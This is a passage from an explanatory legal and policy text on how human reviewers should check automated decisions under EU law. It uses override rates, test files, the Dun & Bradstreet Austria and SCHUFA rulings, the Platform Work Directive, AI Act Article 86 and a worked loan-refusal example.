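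Logs and review times are more reliable evidence of a bad review than of a good one. An official who had twelve pages of receipts open for fifteen seconds did not read them, but one who had them open for half an hour may not have read them either. The authority could set a minimum time below which a second official reviews the file again. It should not present that minimum to officials as a target, because they would then wait longer before clicking and the times would no longer help identify bad reviews. The logs are also personal data about the officials, and using them to monitor individual employees all day creates another data protection problem.

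The authority should make these records at the time of the decision. Years later, an official can usually describe only how the team normally worked, and that kind of account failed on appeal. The Belastingdienst could not explain how the criteria for almost 15% of its tools came about, so it would have particular trouble reconstructing what an official knew about one of them.

### Override rates

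The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the figure outsiders are most likely to ask for. In Poland, for example, employment offices began using a computer questionnaire in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported in 2015 that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

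That looks like rubber-stamping, but a very accurate tool could produce the same figure, so one also has to know how often the tool is wrong.

In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 flagged tax returns contain no error. If officials overturn only 10 flags, they have missed at least 690 of the 700 wrong ones, and more if some of those 10 flags were right. That review is inadequate, however carefully the officials say they worked. If a tool instead gets only 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong, overturning 10 outputs is the same override rate of 1%, but the officials may have found half of the mistakes. That may be good work if the other 10 mistakes were hard to spot.

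Nobody established a true error rate for Poland, and it would be hard to define one because reasonable people can disagree about what help someone needs. But given the override rate, if just 5% of the results were wrong, staff corrected at most about 12% of the mistakes. They could have corrected most of the mistakes only if the questionnaire got nearly 99% of people right. Together with the AP's account of a handbook and a trainer that discouraged changes, this makes deference the likelier explanation for the low override rate.

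A high override rate doesn't prove that a review was good either. One official in the earlier example confirmed 90% of the flags, whether or not the return contained an error. This official overturned the other 10%, about seventeen times the Polish rate, yet the review added no information. The table compares this official with others who handle the same 1,000 flags, 700 of them wrong.

| What the official does | Override rate | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned |
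|---|---|---|---|
| Overturns 10 flags, all correctly | 1% | 10 of 700 | 0 of 300 |
| Confirms 90% regardless of the truth | 10% | 70 of 700 | 30 of 300 |
| Checks documents in every file | 69.5% | 665 of 700 | 30 of 300 |
| Clears everyone | 100% | 700 of 700 | 300 of 300 |

The last two columns are what an authority most wants to know, and it can only estimate them by having someone else decide some of the files again. It could give a random sample of 200 flagged returns to experienced officials who see neither the reason for the flag nor the first official's decision. If they find no error in 140 of the returns, about 70% of the flags are wrong, and the true figure is probably between 63% and 76%. An override rate of 1% would be indefensible even at 63%.

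The second officials also make mistakes, and they may share the first official's habits. Their results are more convincing on questions with a definite answer, such as whether the receipts add up, than on judgments about a taxpayer's intent.

Override rates need the same breakdown as times. An employer whose managers promote a few amber candidates and demote a few green ones may report a reasonable overall rate even though no red candidate ever moves up. The SCHUFA judgment also relied on the outcome for people with insufficient scores, whom banks refused in almost all cases. The rate must not become a quota, because officials who know that their manager expects them to overturn 5% of flags can reach that figure by picking the files that are easiest to clear.

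### Test files

When a tool is rarely wrong, a random sample contains too few mistakes to judge the reviewers. With an error rate of 2%, a sample of 200 would contain about four mistakes. The authority can instead create files with known errors and see whether the reviewers notice them.

Suppose officials catch 45 out of 50 such errors, or 90%. Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is wide, running from about 79% to 96%. The officials may be missing one error in five, or only one in twenty-five. An authority that reports "90% of errors caught" without this range claims more certainty than it has. With 450 out of 500, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 92%.

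The calculation assumes that each file is a separate trial with the same chance of success, which may not be true. If ten officials each handled five files, a result of 45 could mean that five officials missed one error each, or that nine caught everything and the tenth caught nothing. These situations call for different responses, and a good average does not protect the taxpayers whose files the tenth official handles. The authority should check how the misses are distributed, though five files are too few to judge an official who missed one error.

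Some of the test files must contain correct flags. If all the flags are wrong, an official who clears every return scores 100%, and the official in the table who does this would look like the best reviewer in the office. The share of correct flags in the test should be close to the real share, or officials will soon learn that an unusual number of their files contain deliberately wrong flags.

Ideally, officials would not know which files are tests, since most people are more careful when they know they are being tested. But they should know in advance that tests happen and what the authority will do with the results. If a missed error leads to a reprimand, officials may start to protect themselves by requesting unnecessary documents from every taxpayer. Practical details, such as unanswered letters, can also reveal that a taxpayer is invented, so someone has to write the replies. The authority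 must also keep test results out of real people's records. It could also reuse old cases in which it later discovered a mistake, if it removes the details that would identify the taxpayer.

The results depend on which returns the test includes. An authority could use some where only the receipts show that the flag is wrong, and others where the official has to know something about the tool, for example that it treats a blank address field as suspicious. Officials who do well on the receipts but badly on the blank fields need to learn more about the tool. More training on the software will not help those who can explain the tool but miss a valid receipt in the archive. Testing its own staff this way would give an authority better evidence about what its reviewers need to know than any of the rulings provides.

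## Reviewing a decision after the person objects

When the law allows software to make a decision alone, the first person to look at the case is often the one who answers the complaint. If a lender relies on contract or consent as its legal basis for refusing loans automatically, Article 22(3) gives a refused applicant the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the refusal.

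Unlike a tax official who checks a flag, this reviewer examines a decision that already affects the applicant, so the reviewer must be able to reverse it. The applicant has usually said what is wrong with the decision, which gives the reviewer an argument to answer. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the controller has one month to tell the person what it has done about the request, or three months if the request is complex. That can be too long for someone who needs a car to start a new job.

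A person who says "That debt isn't mine" is disputing the facts. They often provide documents the system never had, and a reviewer can judge the objection without knowing anything about the software. Checking the facts again won't answer an applicant who says "You shouldn't count my postcode against me", because the applicant does live there and is objecting to the system's reasoning.

### The €10 phone contract

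*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025, determines how much the applicant may learn about that reasoning. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman the court calls CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain sociodemographic data "equal weighting", which did not enable her to understand her score.

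The agency disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already disclosed enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false, because it showed her to have very good credit. The court's expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

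The Court of Justice held that people subject to a solely automated decision can ask the controller for a readable explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. This right comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, on access to information, but the court explained its purpose through Article 22(3), because people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore provides a binding basis for the explanation that recital 71 mentions but Article 22 omits.

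Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, however complex the system is. For a credit profile, the court suggested it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for instance, that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for longer.

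The court treated the accuracy of the data as a separate matter, covered by the general right to see one's personal data. So someone who says a debt is not theirs relies on a different part of Article 15 than someone who objects to a weighting.

The court held that a controller that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access as a rule whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow this.

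### Can the reviewer know less than the applicant?

The court ruled on what CK may know and did not discuss the agency's own reviewers. Suppose she receives a proper explanation and replies that one of the factors makes no sense in her case. An employee who reviews her objection without having seen the explanation knows less about the decision than she does and would struggle to consider her argument. Yet the court required the explanation so that people could make such arguments effectively.

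The judgment seems to imply that the reviewer in this kind of review should understand the system at least as well as the explanation owed to the applicant would allow. A controller could argue that the organisation owes that explanation, so a specialist can write it while the reviewer decides the case afresh from the facts. This works if the new decision gives the person what they wanted. But if the reviewer confirms the refusal and it still rests partly on the score, nobody has considered the objection to the score.

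Giving the reviewer this explanation adds little work for the controller, which already has to produce it in language that a layperson can follow. The explanation also covers far less than the "precise working" that the AP once asked officials to know. Trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding it from the reviewer, because a company can share its trade secrets with an employee who is bound to keep them.

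The explanation has to be true, though. An employee who relied on the agency's statement about equal weighting would have repeated it to CK in good faith. The explanation also covers only one decision and may leave out how often the system is wrong. Because explanations can persuade people of wrong answers, the reviewer should probably read the applicant's documents before the explanation.

As in the SCHUFA case, the company that made the final decision could not explain the score. CK can herself take the agency's explanation to the operator. An operator that wants its own reviews to work would do better to require such explanations in its contract with the agency.

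Recital 71 also includes the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The Court of Justice used it to support an explanation of the automated decision, but the reviewer should also give reasons. Otherwise someone who loses the review cannot tell whether anyone considered the new documents.

### SCHUFA's trade secrets in the German courts

SCHUFA has been disputing the same duty. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports on four cases brought by people who wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each of them the data it held and a table of the scores it had passed to businesses in the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) notes that they also wanted to see the method behind the tables.

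A regional appeal court in Dresden had ruled at least partly in the claimants' favour. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set aside everything in those judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to Dresden. The claimants must also rewrite two of their requests, which the Federal Court of Justice found too vague.

SCHUFA therefore won all four appeals, but the court's reasons favour it less than the result does. According to Rijo, if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. The court doubted whether the right to this explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

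An applicant rarely knows why a bank refused, and according to the judgments, six appeal courts had asked consumers to prove too much. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) explains the solution. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows closely, the court presumes that the score caused the refusal. This helps consumers more than the Amsterdam appeal court's approach helped Uber's drivers. A bank's records of what its employee considered could probably help to rebut the presumption.

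Hubrig's commentary is still critical, because people can demand the weighting only after the score has harmed them. Someone who wants to know how SCHUFA rates them before applying for a flat cannot demand it. This objection is serious if the aim is public control of scoring, but it matters less for a review under Article 22(3), because anyone who contests a refusal has already been harmed. That person is entitled to the weighting, and a reviewer who has to answer them needs it too.

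The administrative court in Wiesbaden decided OQ's case in late 2025, after referring it to the Court of Justice. The regional chamber of commerce IHK Saarland reports that SCHUFA must describe the procedure it actually used for the individual score, because abstract or general information is not enough. The data protection commissioner of Hesse, who had declined to act, must now act against SCHUFA but may choose how.

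According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the disputed score was 85.96%, and the loan application failed. That score looks respectable to anyone who does not know the scale, so a reviewer who saw it without an explanation might not understand why the software had refused the loan.

SCHUFA has since changed its method. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, dates the reform to 17 March 2026. The new score uses twelve criteria, which Hubrig calls only supposedly transparent. A bank employee could learn the criteria in an afternoon, but the list doesn't show whether each one's weight is justified.

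### Two laws that are more specific

The text of Article 22(3) sets no requirements for the human who intervenes, but the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive does. The directive covers people who work through apps such as Uber, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Article 10 of the Directive requires platforms to have enough people to oversee their automated systems. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority they need, including to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. The staff of the Polish employment offices had no comparable protection. Article 10 also requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. A platform therefore cannot deactivate a driver's account automatically and offer a review afterwards.

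Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss "the facts, circumstances and reasons" with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

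This is probably the closest EU legislation comes to the combined view. A contact person can hardly discuss the facts without knowing the case, or the reasons without knowing something about the system. But the Directive does not define competence, so platforms and courts still have to work out how much the contact person must know. Article 11 also covers decisions that software only supported, so a worker does not first have to prove that no human took a meaningful part, which Uber's drivers had to do in Amsterdam.

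Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but not to a review. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, including those used for credit scoring, if the decision seriously affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such an explanation. Since the EU has postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027, applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then.

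| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, under contract or consent | Taken or supported by an automated system | Based on a listed high-risk AI system |
| What the person can get | Human intervention, a chance to state a view, a way to contest | Explanation, a contact person, a review, and written reasons for serious decisions | Explanation only |
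| What the text requires of the human | Nothing specific | Competence, training and authority | Nothing |
| Time limit | One month, with a possible extension | Two weeks to answer a request for review | None |

Article 86 would still help a bank customer whose application an employee did review. That customer may be unable to use the right in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which concerns solely automated decisions. An explanation of the system's role would show how much the employee had relied on the score.

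### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €8,000. The lender's software adds up points and approves anyone with at least 600. She gets 540. The lender explains that an unpaid phone bill on her credit record lowered her score by 45 points, and that her postcode gave her 25 fewer points than an average postcode would have. She asks for a human review, says that the bill belongs to someone else, and argues that the model penalises her for where she lives.

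Her objection includes a letter from the phone company confirming that the debtor has the same name but a different date of birth. A loan officer who doesn't know how the software works can compare the dates, call the phone company if the letter looks odd, and conclude that the debt isn't hers. The analyst who built the model knows how many points it deducts for a default, but that doesn't help establish whether the default is hers.

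The officer has to make the new decision, for example by applying the lender's rules to the applicant's payslips, rent and other debts. If these clearly support the loan, the officer can approve it without first settling the argument about the postcode. If the officer only deletes the default and runs the software again, it returns 585 points and another refusal. Simply passing this on would leave the decision to the software a second time, which is hardly the human intervention that Article 22(3) requires.

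The wrong entry remains in the credit agency's records, which the lender cannot change. She can demand that the agency correct it, and the agency must normally tell the businesses that received the entry about the correction. The lender should not make her wait for the correction, because its officer already knows that the debt belongs to someone else.

Now suppose her income is borderline and the officer wants to consider the score. The outcome then depends on the postcode. With the default removed and an average postcode, she would have 610 points. Correcting only one of the two would leave her below 600, at 585 or 565.

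The officer can confirm her address, but she never disputed it. The analyst can explain that the postcode stands for how well other people in the area have repaid their loans. The analyst may also know that the figures for this area are based on few borrowers, or that the factor is a poor predictor for people who moved there recently. If she arrived two months ago, that is a good reason to disregard the 25 points. The officer knows when she moved but needs the analyst to explain why it matters, so they have to talk before the officer decides. A reviewer who had the analyst's explanation in writing might be able to decide alone.

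A reviewer cannot tell from the applicant's file whether the lender should use postcodes at all. The postcode may add nothing once the model takes income into account, or it may act as a stand-in for ethnic origin. Someone has to compare thousands of applicants to find out. The applicant cannot do this because she has no access to other people's data, so this part of her objection has to go to the people responsible for testing the model.

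It also has to go to a lawyer. In Germany, a new rule on scoring has applied since 20 November 2026. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) criticised a February draft for banning address data without exception. Under such a ban, the lender would have to remove the postcode even if it predicted repayment perfectly, so an analyst could not justify using it with good statistics.

| Her objection | Who can resolve it | Who else must act |
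|---|---|---|
| The debt belongs to someone else | An officer with her documents | The credit agency, to correct its records |
| The postcode says little about her | An officer with an explanation of the factor, or with the analyst's help | Nobody, if the officer may disregard it |
| The model should not use postcodes | Nobody who sees only her file | The model's testers and a lawyer |

The officer should decide about the loan without waiting for a study of the model, which could easily take longer than the month the lender has to reply. If the evidence on the postcode is too uncertain to defend to the applicant, it is safer to leave it out of her case.

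Some files should go to another reviewer from the start. An officer who can approve loans only up to €5,000 cannot grant an applicant's request for more. An analyst who chose the postcode as a factor may find it hard to judge an objection to it fairly. If the score came from an outside company that refuses to explain it, sending the file to someone else at the lender won't help, and the reviewer should decide without the score.

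Her objection may also matter to people who never complained. If the credit agency matched the debt to her by name alone, other applicants probably have a stranger's debts on their records too. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 300 of them object and 90 succeed. To estimate how many refusals were wrong overall, the lender would have to review a random sample of the 9,700 that nobody contested. The 30% success rate among objectors is probably too high for that group, because people with a good case are more likely to object. But many people with a good case never object, so some of the uncontested refusals are probably wrong too.
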